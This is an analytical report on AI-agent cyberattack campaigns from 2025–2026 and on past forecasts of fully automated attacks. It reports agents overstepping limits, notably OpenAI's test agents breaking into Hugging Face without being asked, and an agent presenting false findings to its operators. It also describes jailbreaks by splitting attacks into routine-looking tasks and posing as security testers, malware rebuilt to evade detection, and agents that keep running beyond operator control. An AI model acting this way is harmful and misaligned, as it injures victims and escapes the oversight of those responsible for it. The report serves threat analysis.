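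Botnets, which are networks of infected devices that follow common orders, come closer because they run on stolen computing power. 360 Netlab's *The Mostly Dead Mozi and Its’ Lingering Bots* describes Mozi, a botnet that 360 Netlab, part of a Chinese security company, first disclosed in December 2019. Mozi mainly flooded websites with traffic to knock them offline, but some of its programs mined cryptocurrency. Stolen computing power and an income resemble milestone 4. However, the devices took their tasks from configuration files and checked that each file carried a valid signature, and both mining programs that 360 Netlab examined used the same wallet, so Mozi's creators had decided what it would do and where its earnings would go.

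Mozi is also a good test of milestone 5. Chinese police detained its authors in 2021 with 360 Netlab's help, and the updates stopped. But the infected devices communicated directly with one another, without relying on a central server, and kept infecting new ones every day. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that most botnets made of internet-connected devices now have worm-like parts that can keep working after their authors are arrested. A researcher at the security firm Radware told the site that a botnet called Hoaxcalls had caused a similar problem after a takedown in April 2020.

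Like Morris, Mozi's creators had fixed the rules before they lost the ability to intervene. 360 Netlab expected the network to shrink unevenly but perhaps survive for a long time. That forecast suggests a way to tell an orphaned botnet from an agent that no longer needs its operator. An orphaned botnet repeats itself and shrinks as people replace or repair their devices, while the agent would keep adapting. It would find new ways in when the old ones closed and rebuild its servers after a takedown, which IAPS lists among the jobs that human operators might otherwise do. Investigators could compare logs from before and after the operator's arrest. If the operator had become nominal, the attacks should keep changing at about the same rate. Continued attacks alone would not show this, since a worm can repeat the same attack indefinitely.

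An arrest also doesn't prove that an operation has no operator. When the Mozi botnet shut down in 2023, researchers at the security firm ESET suspected its own operators of shutting it down, possibly under pressure from the Chinese authorities (Paganini, 2023, *Who is behind the Mozi Botnet kill switch?*). If ESET was right, somebody could still control a network that had looked abandoned for two years. Police therefore have to find out whether anyone else holds the keys.

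An attack made despite the operator's objection would be clearer evidence, as long as the agent received the objection. If a log shows an order to stop, the agent's acknowledgement and then a new attack, an innocent explanation is unlikely. Without the acknowledgement, the software may have lost the order, as OpenClaw lost its user's instruction not to act alone.

### A crime that nobody wanted

Milestone 6 involves no nominal operator, because a nominal operator wants some crime and the people who set up this agent did not. "Crime" therefore needs a definition that does not depend on a criminal. Campedelli distinguishes behaviour that departs from what people expect of a system, behaviour that breaks codified rules, and behaviour that falls under criminal law, such as fraud or unauthorised intrusion. Only the third kind counts towards this milestone, meaning conduct for which a court could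 convict a person who did it deliberately. Breaking into another company's network would count, but deleting a user's emails against their wishes would not.

Investigators would need every instruction the agent received, including the developer's, and would have to show that none asked for a crime. They would also need to know what the agent had read, because if an adversary hid instructions in a document it opened, somebody did want the crime. IAPS lists such manipulation as one of three ways operators could lose control of an agent. The other two are that the agent's aims diverge from theirs and that many agents, each working as designed, interact badly. The instructions would not always show what the user wanted, since a person who hoped for a crime but was careful not to ask for one would type the same words as Krook's innocent user who wanted lots of money.

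OpenAI's July 2026 test, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, seems to meet this milestone. Woodward and Rogoyski object to the common description of the models as having "gone rogue", because people had disabled safeguards, isolated the test badly and told the models to find complex paths through a computer system. They make a good argument about who was to blame, but they do not identify anybody who wanted to break into Hugging Face.

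The test also explains why the milestones need not be reached in the order they are numbered in the table. An AI company can reach milestone 6 by accident, while running its most capable models with safeguards switched off, before any criminal has reached milestones 2 to 5. The others can come in almost any order. An agent could attack a victim that nobody had suggested and then need a person's help to get past an error, which would meet milestone 2 without milestone 1. An operator could name one company and leave the agent to find the most profitable way to harm it. An agent could rent its own servers but attack only the people its operator had named.

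Some milestones are stronger evidence than others that the operator has become nominal. This happens mainly when the agent chooses the victim and the damage without anyone reviewing the choice. If the operation also pays for itself and continues after an arrest, the operator may be unable to take control back. A forecast of "autonomous attacks" by a certain year could be right by one milestone and wrong by the others.

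### What existing scales measure

Most existing scales measure what an attacker or an AI system can do. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), a RAND report, offers questions to help governments decide how to respond to AI systems that can plan and carry out cyberattacks, while the capabilities and timing are still uncertain. The possible responses range from diplomacy to law enforcement. The ability to plan and carry out an attack bears on milestone 1, but a model can plan equally well whether a criminal approves every target or takes no part in the attack. Even complete automation would not show who chose the victim, as the Morris worm illustrates.

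RAND also has a five-level scale, summarised by IAPS, for the resources behind an operation. OC1, the lowest level, is an amateur with up to $1,000 and several days. OC3 is a criminal syndicate that can put ten people and $1 million into one operation, and OC5 is a leading state that can commit 1,000 people and $1 billion. Because the scale measures resources and not who directs the operation, an agent that chose a dentist as its target and wiped the patients' records on its own initiative might rank at the bottom. IAPS gives the Colonial Pipeline attack, which people directed, as an example of what OC3 actors can do.

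IAPS uses that scale to define highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, or HACCAs. A HACCA must be able to start and sustain operations through every stage of an intrusion, against well-defended networks and without human supervision. It must perform at OC3 or above, roughly the work of ten experienced hackers over several months. IAPS expects such agents to rely on five core tactics: building infrastructure, coordinating many copies, acquiring computing power and money, evading detection and shutdown, and improving themselves. These tactics match milestones 1 and 4 well, along with much of milestone 5. The HACCA definition is stricter than the milestones, though, since an agent that robbed a badly protected shop without human supervision would meet milestone 1 but fall far short of being a HACCA.

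Saito and colleagues' five levels instead record what the operator decided, so they are the best guide to milestone 2. They do not cover how an operation pays for itself or what happens after an arrest.

| Milestone | Operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) | HACCA definition and tactics | Five levels of operator choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unattended intrusion | No | Yes, at a high level of skill | No, approval is separate |
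| 2. Choice of victim | No | Not directly | Yes |
| 3. Choice of crime, damage or demand | No | Not directly | Partly |
| 4. Own computing power, accounts and money | No | Yes | No |
| 5. Continues without the operator | No | Mostly | No |
| 6. Crime that nobody wanted | No | Partly, as a loss of control | No |

IAPS treats a HACCA as a tool that becomes a threat actor in its own right if its operators permanently lose the ability to direct it, modify it or shut it down. Many agents with nominal operators would fall between the two. A criminal who tells an agent to extort money from whomever it can and then goes to bed has not lost control in this sense, because they could stop the agent in the morning. But they are not using that control overnight, and the agent may wipe a hospital's backups before they wake up.

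## Reported campaigns from 2025 and 2026 against those milestones

Investigators rarely have both the operator's instructions and a full log of what the agent did, so several conclusions below are tentative. This section covers espionage as well as crime for profit, because spies and criminals use much the same tools and some espionage cases are among the best documented.

### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

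The group's harness split each attack into small technical jobs and passed them to separate copies of Claude, so that each job looked routine. The operators also posed as employees of security firms testing defences. Claude then mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on one system after another and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. It kept notes as it went, so the operators could interrupt a campaign and resume it later.

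The operators kept the choices that matter most for the milestones. They entered the targets and approved the step from scouting to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords to move deeper into a network, and the final selection of data to take. In its shorter announcement of the case, Anthropic estimated perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. The full report gives timings instead of a count. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the next step. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes on the result.

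Nobody outside the group knows how much thought the operators gave the proposals in those minutes. A refusal would be the best sign that the approvals constrained the agent, but Anthropic does not report any. In the first example, Claude had tested its exploit and confirmed that it worked before the operator reviewed anything.

The operators also based their approvals on reports that Claude had written. They had to weed out false findings by hand, including passwords that did not work and publicly available information presented as critical discoveries. Anthropic describes this tendency to report false findings as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It may have kept the operators more involved than they meant to be, since a more accurate model would have given them less reason to read its reports carefully.

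Some outside experts doubted the account when it appeared. Anthropic's report contained none of the technical traces that other companies would need to look for the same attackers in their own logs, and it did not explain why the company held a Chinese state group responsible. Anthropic based its estimate that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, so the figure measures how much work passed through Claude. These complaints are fair, but GTG-1002 meets none of the milestones even as Anthropic described it. If Anthropic exaggerated Claude's part, people did more than it claimed, and the campaign was even further from meeting them.

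### JADEPUFFER

In July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig announced what it considered the first documented case of agentic ransomware. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an extortion attack that a language model carried out from end to end. Sysdig gave the name JADEPUFFER to the operator, about whom it knows almost nothing.

The agent got in through a known flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications, on a server exposed to the internet. It searched that server for passwords and for keys to AI services, cloud accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. Then it attacked a separate production database server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It then deleted whole databases.

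Sysdig captured more than 600 payloads, pieces of code an attacker sends to run on a victim's machine. Many contained plain-English comments about the code's purpose and the most valuable databases, and people seldom comment code they will use only once. The agent also understood and acted on text that Sysdig had apparently planted on the Langflow server for an intruder to read, which a fixed script could not have done.

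In one recovery that drew particular attention, the agent created an administrator account on the second machine, tried to log in and failed. It tested two possible causes, and 31 seconds after the failure it sent a 15-line correction that deleted the account and rebuilt it properly. Eleven seconds later it logged in. The correction fitted the particular mistake, which distinguishes an agent from a script, and it came too quickly for a person to have diagnosed the problem and typed the fix. Somebody may still have been watching, ready to step in, but with a run of such corrections that person would have had little to do.

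Sysdig knows much less about what happened beforehand. The agent logged into the database server using the password for the server's most powerful account, but Sysdig never saw the agent find that password. It could have come from an earlier break-in, a broker or the operator. If the operator supplied it, the operator probably chose the victim too, and Clark does call the server the intended target. Sysdig also did not see the agent's instructions, so it doesn't know how detailed they were.

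The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved or sent it, so a victim who paid could not have recovered the records. A comment in the agent's code mentioned a backup of the deleted databases on another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of one. Ransomware crews depend on victims believing that payment works, so failing to keep the key undermines the extortion. The operator may have forgotten to mention the key, the agent may have failed to follow an instruction to keep it, or the operator may never have intended to return the records.

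In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, Scholes (2026) quoted an objection from Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, that many second-hand reports applied the name JADEPUFFER to the agent instead of the operator and lost sight of the person. In his view, an unskilled human directed the model, let it encrypt a system without making sure they had the keys, and did not provide their own Bitcoin address. He worries that people will blame AI for what criminals do and will fear agents that choose their own targets.

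Walton is right that a person was behind the agent and that a court could hold that person responsible. Nothing Sysdig captured shows the agent choosing its victim. But the missing key and missing address, which Walton cites as evidence that the human directed the attack, suggest the opposite, because they are choices the operator failed to make. If the operator gave no instruction about the key, a more careful model might have saved it, and the victim's permanent loss would then depend partly on the model's tendencies. An amateur who gives an agent a vague goal is already partway to being a nominal operator. Neither Walton nor Sysdig has seen the instructions, so his statement that bad actors still control and direct these attacks is partly an assumption, though a reasonable one.

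The two companies also describe the payment address differently. Scholes's summary lists the lack of a Bitcoin address among the operator's failings, but Clark reports that the ransom note contained one. The address is a standard example in Bitcoin's developer documentation, so a model could have reproduced it from its training data. It also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin. Sysdig cannot tell whether the agent made the address up or the operator supplied it. Walton said that the operator "didn't provide their bitcoin address", and he may have meant only that the address was somebody else's.

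Less than three weeks after the first report, *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) described the operator's return to the same Langflow server. The ransom note gave the same contact address. This time the agent tried to install a finished ransomware program that encrypts about 180 file types, including most formats companies use to store AI models. A built-in public key protects the encryption key, so whoever holds the matching private key can restore the files. The program also accepts a label for each job, which Sysdig takes as a sign that the operator was tracking machines across a larger campaign.

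Somebody had therefore fixed the most embarrassing fault of the first attack, perhaps after reading Sysdig's account of it. Sysdig interprets this as the work of an operator who invests in reusable tools between campaigns. The agent still improvised when it could not download the program, spending under six minutes writing and revising scripts to get around the problem. But the finished program already specified which files to encrypt and how, while the first agent appears to have worked out much of that during the attack. On this evidence, the operator directed more of the second attack than of the first.

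The change may have a financial motive. After the first attack, ZeroFox, another security company, judged that the payloads agents currently produce are unreliable and likely to generate extortion demands that do not work. An operator who wants the ransom therefore has a reason to take such choices back from the agent.

The first attack probably meets milestone 1, an intrusion that runs from entry to harm with no human input, although Sysdig inferred from the agent's speed and style that no person was involved. It meets part of milestone 3, because the agent ranked the databases it destroyed and may have invented the payment details. It provides no evidence for the other milestones.

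### Anthropic's cases of September 2026

In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic described a Russian-speaking espionage operation that it calls GTG-20006 and links to Midnight Blizzard, a group that public reporting connects with the Russian state. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its agents researched and registered web domains, sent phishing messages and monitored the results. They also checked whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware and, if so, altered and rebuilt it until it was no longer detected.

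People largely supervised the group's toolkit rather than operating it. Anthropic writes that the human engaged mainly to revise the written instructions behind the workflows. But inside victims' networks, the AI ran commands, collected passwords and moved between machines "under the actor's direction". Anthropic's general finding that people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data applies here too.

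Editing instructions is also a way of directing an operation, possibly a stronger one than approving individual steps, since each edit applies to every later run. A different model might have been worse at disguising the software, but it would have had the same targets. GTG-20006 meets none of the milestones. Its automatic registration of domains is a small step towards milestone 4, under which an operation obtains its own resources, but Anthropic does not suggest that the agents also obtained the money.

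A Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, came closer to letting agents choose victims. Two of its operators, both undergraduates, ran research into software flaws and 13 agents that collected published material, and both projects continued while the two were away. Another workflow searched the internet for exposed systems, starting from sectors the operators had chosen, and each round's findings added targets to the next.

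This begins to meet milestone 2, because agents were extending the target list. But the operators stepped back in when the automated work produced an opening, and according to Anthropic they concentrated their hands-on effort on victims in China, even though the workflows ranged worldwide. People were still choosing which of the agents' finds to pursue. The unattended work does not meet milestone 5, because its owners could have stopped it when they came back.

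GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel booking platforms, used a file that set the scope for each target. In a separate pipeline, agents found and exploited weaknesses in live web applications without human supervision. When the criminal obtained a victim's keys to AI services, the operation switched to those keys, so the victim paid for the next stage of the attack. The criminal then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed. The use of stolen keys meets part of milestone 4, and the unsupervised pipeline meets part of milestone 1. But the criminal chose the goal and used the scope files to set where the agents looked.

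A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. The attack did not reach milestone 2, even if the affiliate had never heard of most of those customers, because the choice of provider determined the victims, and any competent model ordered to take everything would have found the same 200.

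Google's investigators found a similar division of labour. Help Net Security reported on a suspected criminal who used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run a mass password theft in under six hours. Without manual intervention, the agents scanned for weaknesses, fixed their own errors and changed the addresses they appeared to work from. They compromised thousands of third-party passwords and keys. The operator seems to have given almost all the direction at the start, so the decisive evidence would be how much the instructions specified.

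### The agent that Symantec captured

The security company Symantec found such instructions in October 2026, when it captured an agent whose makers had built it to take up to 100,000 actions without approval. Symantec recorded only the instructions, and the attacks did not run. Sysdig saw JADEPUFFER's actions but not its instructions.

An attack that did not happen meets no milestone. Instructions alone can show that an operator meant to give up approval, but not whether the agent would have got past its first unexpected error or whom it would then have harmed. The figure of 100,000 is also only an allowance. JADEPUFFER's agent did its damage with some 600 payloads, and an agent that gets stuck can use up a very large allowance without achieving anything.

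### exploit_agent

On 16 November 2026 Google described a system, which it called exploit_agent, that it had found on a server left open to the internet. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the system uses several language models to compare the code of popular web applications before and after a security update. It works out which flaw the update fixed, drafts an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) and runs it.

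Software makers reveal such flaws by fixing them, but the flaws stay open on every machine whose owner has not yet installed the update. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that these flaws are easier for an AI model to find than unknown ones, because it mainly has to read two versions of the code and the maker's notes on what changed instead of searching a whole program.

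Press accounts differ on how much of the attack the system carried out. Otto (2026) wrote in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that AI had run every stage of the intrusion without a human in the loop. Hindustan Times described software doing a hacker's work from start to finish. By these accounts, exploit_agent would fully meet milestone 1.

Google claimed less, saying in the sentence Otto quotes that attackers had automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, described the same scope in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*: finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to gain access to organisations. Neither statement covers the later steps that milestone 1 requires.

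The server's contents probably encouraged the wider reading. It held data stolen from victims, along with scripts for exploring a network, guessing passwords, planting back doors and removing rival hackers' back doors. A human intruder would keep the same scripts, though a reader could easily take them as parts of one unattended attack. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not establish that the data was stolen using an exploit from this system. Google also did not name the operator or give the number of victims.

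Google's expectations also favour the narrow reading. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that the company expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months. This suggests Google did not think it had just found a fully autonomous attack, unless it had found one it considered unsophisticated. However, Google added to the confusion by titling a short summary for general readers *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*.

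It is less clear whether the operator or the system chose the victims. Records on the server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. The operator may have restricted the system to such sites, or selected them from its results afterwards. Without a restriction, the system would attack anyone who ran a popular application and was slow to update it, which is closer to the Morris worm's fixed rules than to an agent comparing possible victims.

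Google also gives no success rate. After developers fixed two flaws on 21 October in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online, and most of them did not work. Otto reports that AI probably wrote them. The comment in exploit_agent's configuration file that calls it a "pilot" suggests its operator was also still testing it.

Google's report also described an August campaign in which attackers used language models to test known weaknesses in PaperCut, an Australian print-management program, and to compile lists of targets. The attackers then went after hundreds of organisations. The models played little part in choosing the victims, because the attackers had already decided to target PaperCut's customers and the lists only identified the vulnerable ones.

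### ARTEX

The FBI's alert of 13 November concerned ARTEX, a tool that many groups had adopted, whereas Exploit_agent was one operator's system. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX in July 2026 and says it was meant for authorised penetration testing. According to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*, the operator states an objective in plain language and ARTEX's agents turn it into commands with minimal human input. The developer withdrew the tool on 8 October, but copies continued to circulate, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

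ARTEX relies on an external AI model. In Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the FBI reports that attackers most often use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which are cheap and do not visibly refuse requests described as penetration testing. Some intrusions went from initial targeting to administrator-level access in under three hours. The FBI adds that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run several complex operations at once.

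None of this establishes how much people directed the attacks. ARTEX accepts either the name of a specific bank or a request to find any company worth stealing from. Recognisable human groups were behind the incidents in the alert. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations and the theft of about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX. In a separate case, a Chinese-speaking attacker used it with Claude Code agents against three South Korean banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people.

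Arrests like these are a chance to test for milestone 5, but iAfrica mentions no attacks that continued after the seven suspects lost access to their agents.

Accounts of the largest incident again differ over what the attackers achieved. In October they compromised a backup service run by ConnectWise, a software company, and used it to reach its customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. Infosecurity Magazine reported that this gave them access to more than 2,250 customers. The FBI statement in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) refers to "attempted authentication", meaning attempts to log in. Huntress, a security company, identified at least 162 compromised customers, about 7 per cent of the magazine's figure, though it may not have seen them all. Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with China.

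The strongest evidence for milestone 4 comes from Amazon, which runs decoy systems that record what attackers do. In The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, Amazon describes a large operation that used ARTEX agents to steal keys to AI models between early October and early November. Amazon calls the operation "self-sustaining" because it used the stolen keys to run the models that hunted for more keys.

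GTG-50020 had also run on stolen keys, but this operation repeated the cycle on a large scale. Stolen keys cover only the use of models, though, not servers and accounts. Decoys record only the victim's side of an operation, so they cannot easily show whether a person was collecting the keys and loading them back in. Amazon attributed the activity it recorded to several separate groups linked to China, with moderate confidence.

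### The campaigns side by side

All the operators in the table wanted some kind of intrusion or theft, so none of the campaigns could meet milestone 6, a crime that nobody wanted. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test had no criminal operator, so the table omits them.

| Campaign | What people chose | What remains unknown | Milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Targets, the move to exploitation, use of stolen passwords, data to take | Whether the operators ever refused a proposal | None |
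| JADEPUFFER, first attack | Possibly the victim | The instructions, the source of the database password, who supplied the payment address | 1 probably, 3 in part |
| JADEPUFFER, second attack | Probably the ransomware program and the files it encrypts | The instructions, and whether anyone guided the agent during the attack | 1 possibly |
| GTG-20006 | Targets, workflow instructions, review of stolen data | How closely a person directed commands inside victims' networks | None |
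| GTG-10007 | Sectors to search, which openings to pursue | Whether anyone reviewed the targets that agents added | 2 in part |
| GTG-50020 | The prize and the scope for each target | How far any single intrusion ran unattended | 1 and 4 in part |
| Symantec's captured agent | An allowance of up to 100,000 actions without approval | What the agent would have done | None, as no attack ran |
| exploit_agent | Possibly a preference for French websites | Who carried out the steps after entry, and how often the exploits worked | 1 in part |
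| ARTEX, theft of AI keys | Presumably the objective | Whether a person handled the keys and servers | 4 in part |
| ARTEX, other attacks | An objective in plain language | How much each group decided beyond the objective | Not shown |

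## Past forecasts of fully automated attacks and how they turned out

Between December 2022 and early 2026, security companies, government agencies and independent experts forecast when AI would carry out whole attacks. The campaigns of 2025 and 2026 make it possible to check those forecasts. A fair check needs the forecast's date, its exact words, what would have counted as correct, and the result. The results below rely on what companies and agencies had published by mid-November 2026, so a forecast judged wrong may have come true in an attack that nobody noticed or that the victim kept quiet.

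### A Finnish timetable from 2022

In December 2022 Traficom, Finland's transport and communications agency, published *The security threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks*, a study by Aksela, Marchal and colleagues at the security company WithSecure. They sorted the ways attackers might use AI into three periods. Within two years, they expected better phishing, impersonation and password guessing. Two to five years out, from December 2024 to December 2027, they expected AI to automate finding software flaws and running attack campaigns. They put campaigns that plan themselves, and malware that makes its own decisions, more than five years away.

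The middle prediction was right. Exploit_agent, which Google described in November 2026, automated both the discovery and exploitation of flaws. Another prediction was that less skilled attackers would be using AI within five years. The FBI's description of ARTEX, which lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations, fits that prediction well.

The forecasts were too cautious about the last period, after December 2027. One ability they placed there was adapting an attack as it unfolds. According to a report published in July 2026, JADEPUFFER's agent did this when it worked out why its login had failed and fixed the problem. Another was disguising malware, which GTG-20006's agents did whenever security products began to detect it.

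Aksela and colleagues had sensible reasons for expecting a long wait. An AI that learned by trial and error would crash the victim's system or give itself away. Models of the time wrote good prose but struggled with anything as strict as code. A model capable of acting alone would also be too large to hide inside malware. Models have since learned to write code, and attackers have avoided the size problem by having their software send requests to a model on someone else's servers. None of the campaigns described above used malware with a model inside it, so the prediction about such malware has not failed. In the forecast, attackers wanted it partly so that it could stop contacting its controllers, and a program that calls a remote model for each decision doesn't offer that advantage.

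### Two British judgements

In January 2024, the NCSC published its first forecast on the subject, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. The NCSC expected AI to help mainly with phishing, scouting and sorting stolen data over the next two years. It thought that writing malware, developing exploits and moving through a victim's network would still rely on human expertise, and that even the most capable states would get only minimal help from AI with moving through networks.

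This described 2024 well. It was less accurate by September 2025, when GTG-1002's operators had Claude write exploits and try stolen passwords on one system after another. The operators still needed some expertise to weed out Claude's false findings, but "minimal" understates the help they got.

The NCSC made a more specific judgement in May 2025. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* called the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" unlikely "to 2027", and added that skilled attackers would need to stay in the loop. The agency uses a standard scale of probability terms, on which "unlikely" means about 25 to 35 per cent, according to the UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment*.

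A common way to score a forecast like this is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

(p − o)²

Reading "unlikely" as a 30 per cent chance gives the NCSC's forecast a Brier score of 0.09 if no fully automated attack appears and 0.49 if one does. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way. A single event can't show whether 30 per cent was the right number, because about three in ten of the events an agency calls "unlikely" should happen if it uses the word well.

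In mid-November 2026, the NCSC's forecast looked likely to prove the more accurate one. Google had reported no fully autonomous pipelines in September, and in November it still expected sophisticated autonomous attacks to be some months away. JADEPUFFER's first attack was probably automated from entry to ransom note, but the attack is hard to call advanced because the agent got in through a known flaw and then lost the only key to the victim's records.

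The forecast's wording could still change this. "To 2027" might mean until the year begins or until it ends, and an attack in March 2027 would count against the agency only under the second reading. "Development" is also a lower bar than use. The agent Symantec captured had instructions for a long unattended attack, so somebody could argue that its makers had developed one even though it never ran.

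The agency's more confident predictions have been more accurate. It thought AI would almost certainly help attackers exploit known flaws before system owners installed the fixes, and exploit_agent's operator built it for that purpose.

### Predictions for 2026

In its Cybersecurity Forecast 2026, released on 4 November 2025 and summarised in *Preparing for Threats to Come* (Greenberg, 2025), Google expected attackers to move from using AI as an exception to using it "as the norm", and to speed up every stage of their attacks. It did not predict that people would stop directing the attacks. CRN Asia's *Google Cloud says AI will drive both sides of the cyber war* turned this into the stronger claim that AI would run attackers' operations.

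Google was probably right about the direction, but nobody can say whether AI became the norm without knowing what share of all attacks used it. Anthropic found that AI carried out or coordinated steps in most of the operations it described, but those were notable cases of people misusing Claude, so the finding doesn't show how common AI was across all attacks. CRN Asia's version is easier to check, and it was wrong, because people in the documented campaigns set targets, reviewed stolen data and fixed faulty tools throughout 2026.

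*The AI-fication of Cyberthreats*, from the security company Trend Micro, went further than Google, predicting "fully automated" ransomware operations that "scan, exploit, and extort with minimal human input". Those two descriptions conflict unless the human input comes before the operation starts. The press version left out the mention of human input. According to Knowles (2025), in *AI-powered cybercrime to become fully automated by 2026*, the company expected criminals to run entire campaigns without human intervention. Its researcher Ryan Flores said that in 2026 cybercrime would turn from a service industry into "a fully automated one".

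Trend Micro's own wording was right if one attack is enough to confirm it, because JADEPUFFER's first attack scanned, exploited and tried to extort with little or no human input. Flores's claim about the whole trade was wrong, because criminals were still selling each other services in 2026, including access to stolen AI accounts. Knowles also reported that chatbots would negotiate ransoms, but none did in the campaigns described above.

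Michael Freeman, head of threat intelligence at the security company Armis, predicted in SecurityWeek's *Cyber Insights 2026* that by mid-2026 at least one major global enterprise would suffer a breach "caused or significantly advanced by a fully autonomous agentic AI system". TechInformed's *2026 the year an individual operates like a nation state* repeated the prediction under a heading that referred to the "first autonomous breach" and left out "significantly advanced by".

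No campaign described above clearly fulfils Freeman's forecast. GTG-1002 broke into a handful of organisations and some of its targets were large, but people approved the main steps, and the campaign ended before 2026. Sysdig announced JADEPUFFER in July and did not identify a major enterprise as the victim. OpenAI's experimental agents got into parts of Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 without anyone asking them to, which may be the closest match, though Freeman didn't have such a case in mind. It would count only if July is still the middle of the year, Hugging Face is a major global enterprise, and the attacker doesn't have to be a criminal.

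The same collection included a less dramatic prediction that proved more accurate. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint Security warned that criminals wouldn't understand ransomware that AI had written for them, so they couldn't fix a decryption tool that failed, and victims would stop paying once word got out. Baker set no date. JADEPUFFER's first victim could not have recovered the records by paying, but by the second attack the operator had a finished program with a recoverable key.

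### Claims that autonomy had arrived, or had not

In October 2025 the security specialists Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Bruce Schneier wrote in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay on Schneier on Security, that AI agents could already "completely automate a criminal's command to maximize profit". They gave no dates for what would follow and called their scenarios speculations, so most of the essay can't be scored as a forecast.

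No campaign described above fully supports their claim about maximising profit. Their best evidence was the extortionist Anthropic had reported that August. They wrote that he had automated the entire attack process, but he had chosen extortion himself. Most of their other examples were about finding flaws. For instance, in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition, seven teams' systems found 54 new vulnerabilities in four hours of computing. Finding flaws quickly helps a criminal, but somebody still has to choose a victim and get paid.

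Two months later, Axios' *AI models are perfecting their hacking skills* reported the opposite, that fully autonomous attacks were still out of reach because attackers needed specialised tools, human operators or jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Its example was GTG-1002, whose operators had to persuade Claude that it was doing a routine security test.

The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, also found in February 2026 that attacks were not yet fully automated. It cited the failures in long attacks described earlier, such as agents losing track of their work and needing human help with simple errors.

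Both were right when they were published, but they became outdated to different degrees over the next few months. JADEPUFFER's agent corrected its failed login in 31 seconds, which is hard to reconcile with the point about simple errors. But it never saved its encryption key, which may be a case of losing track. An attack could also run unattended and still fail Axios's test, since an operator can jailbreak a model in the evening and leave it running all night.

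### The scores

| Forecast | Claim | What would count as a hit | Result by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aksela and colleagues, December 2022 | AI automates flaw-finding and campaigns in two to five years | Real attackers doing so by December 2027 | Hit |
| Aksela and colleagues, December 2022 | Self-planned campaigns and autonomous malware take over five years | None before December 2027 | Too late on adaptation and disguise, still open on malware with a model inside |
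| NCSC, January 2024 | Exploits and movement through networks rely on human expertise in the near term | AI gives little help with either for two years | Right for 2024, doubtful for late 2025 |
| NCSC, May 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely to 2027 | None developed by the deadline | Holding |
| Schneier on Security, October 2025 | Agents can already automate a command to maximise profit | One campaign that does so | No full example |
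| Greenberg, November 2025 | AI becomes the norm for attackers | Most attacks use it | Cannot be scored |
| CRN Asia, on the same forecast | AI runs criminals' operations | Typical campaigns run without people directing them | Miss |
| Trend Micro, November 2025 | Automated ransomware with minimal human input | One such attack, or most of them | Hit for one, miss for most |
| Flores in Knowles, November 2025 | Cybercrime becomes fully automated in 2026 | Most cybercrime runs without human input | Miss |
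| Freeman in SecurityWeek, for 2026 | An autonomous system breaches a major enterprise by mid-2026 | One named victim | No clear case |
| Axios, December 2025 | Autonomous attacks out of reach | None at that date | Right, but JADEPUFFER came within seven months |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Agents fail in long attacks without human help | None at that date | Right, but JADEPUFFER came within five months |

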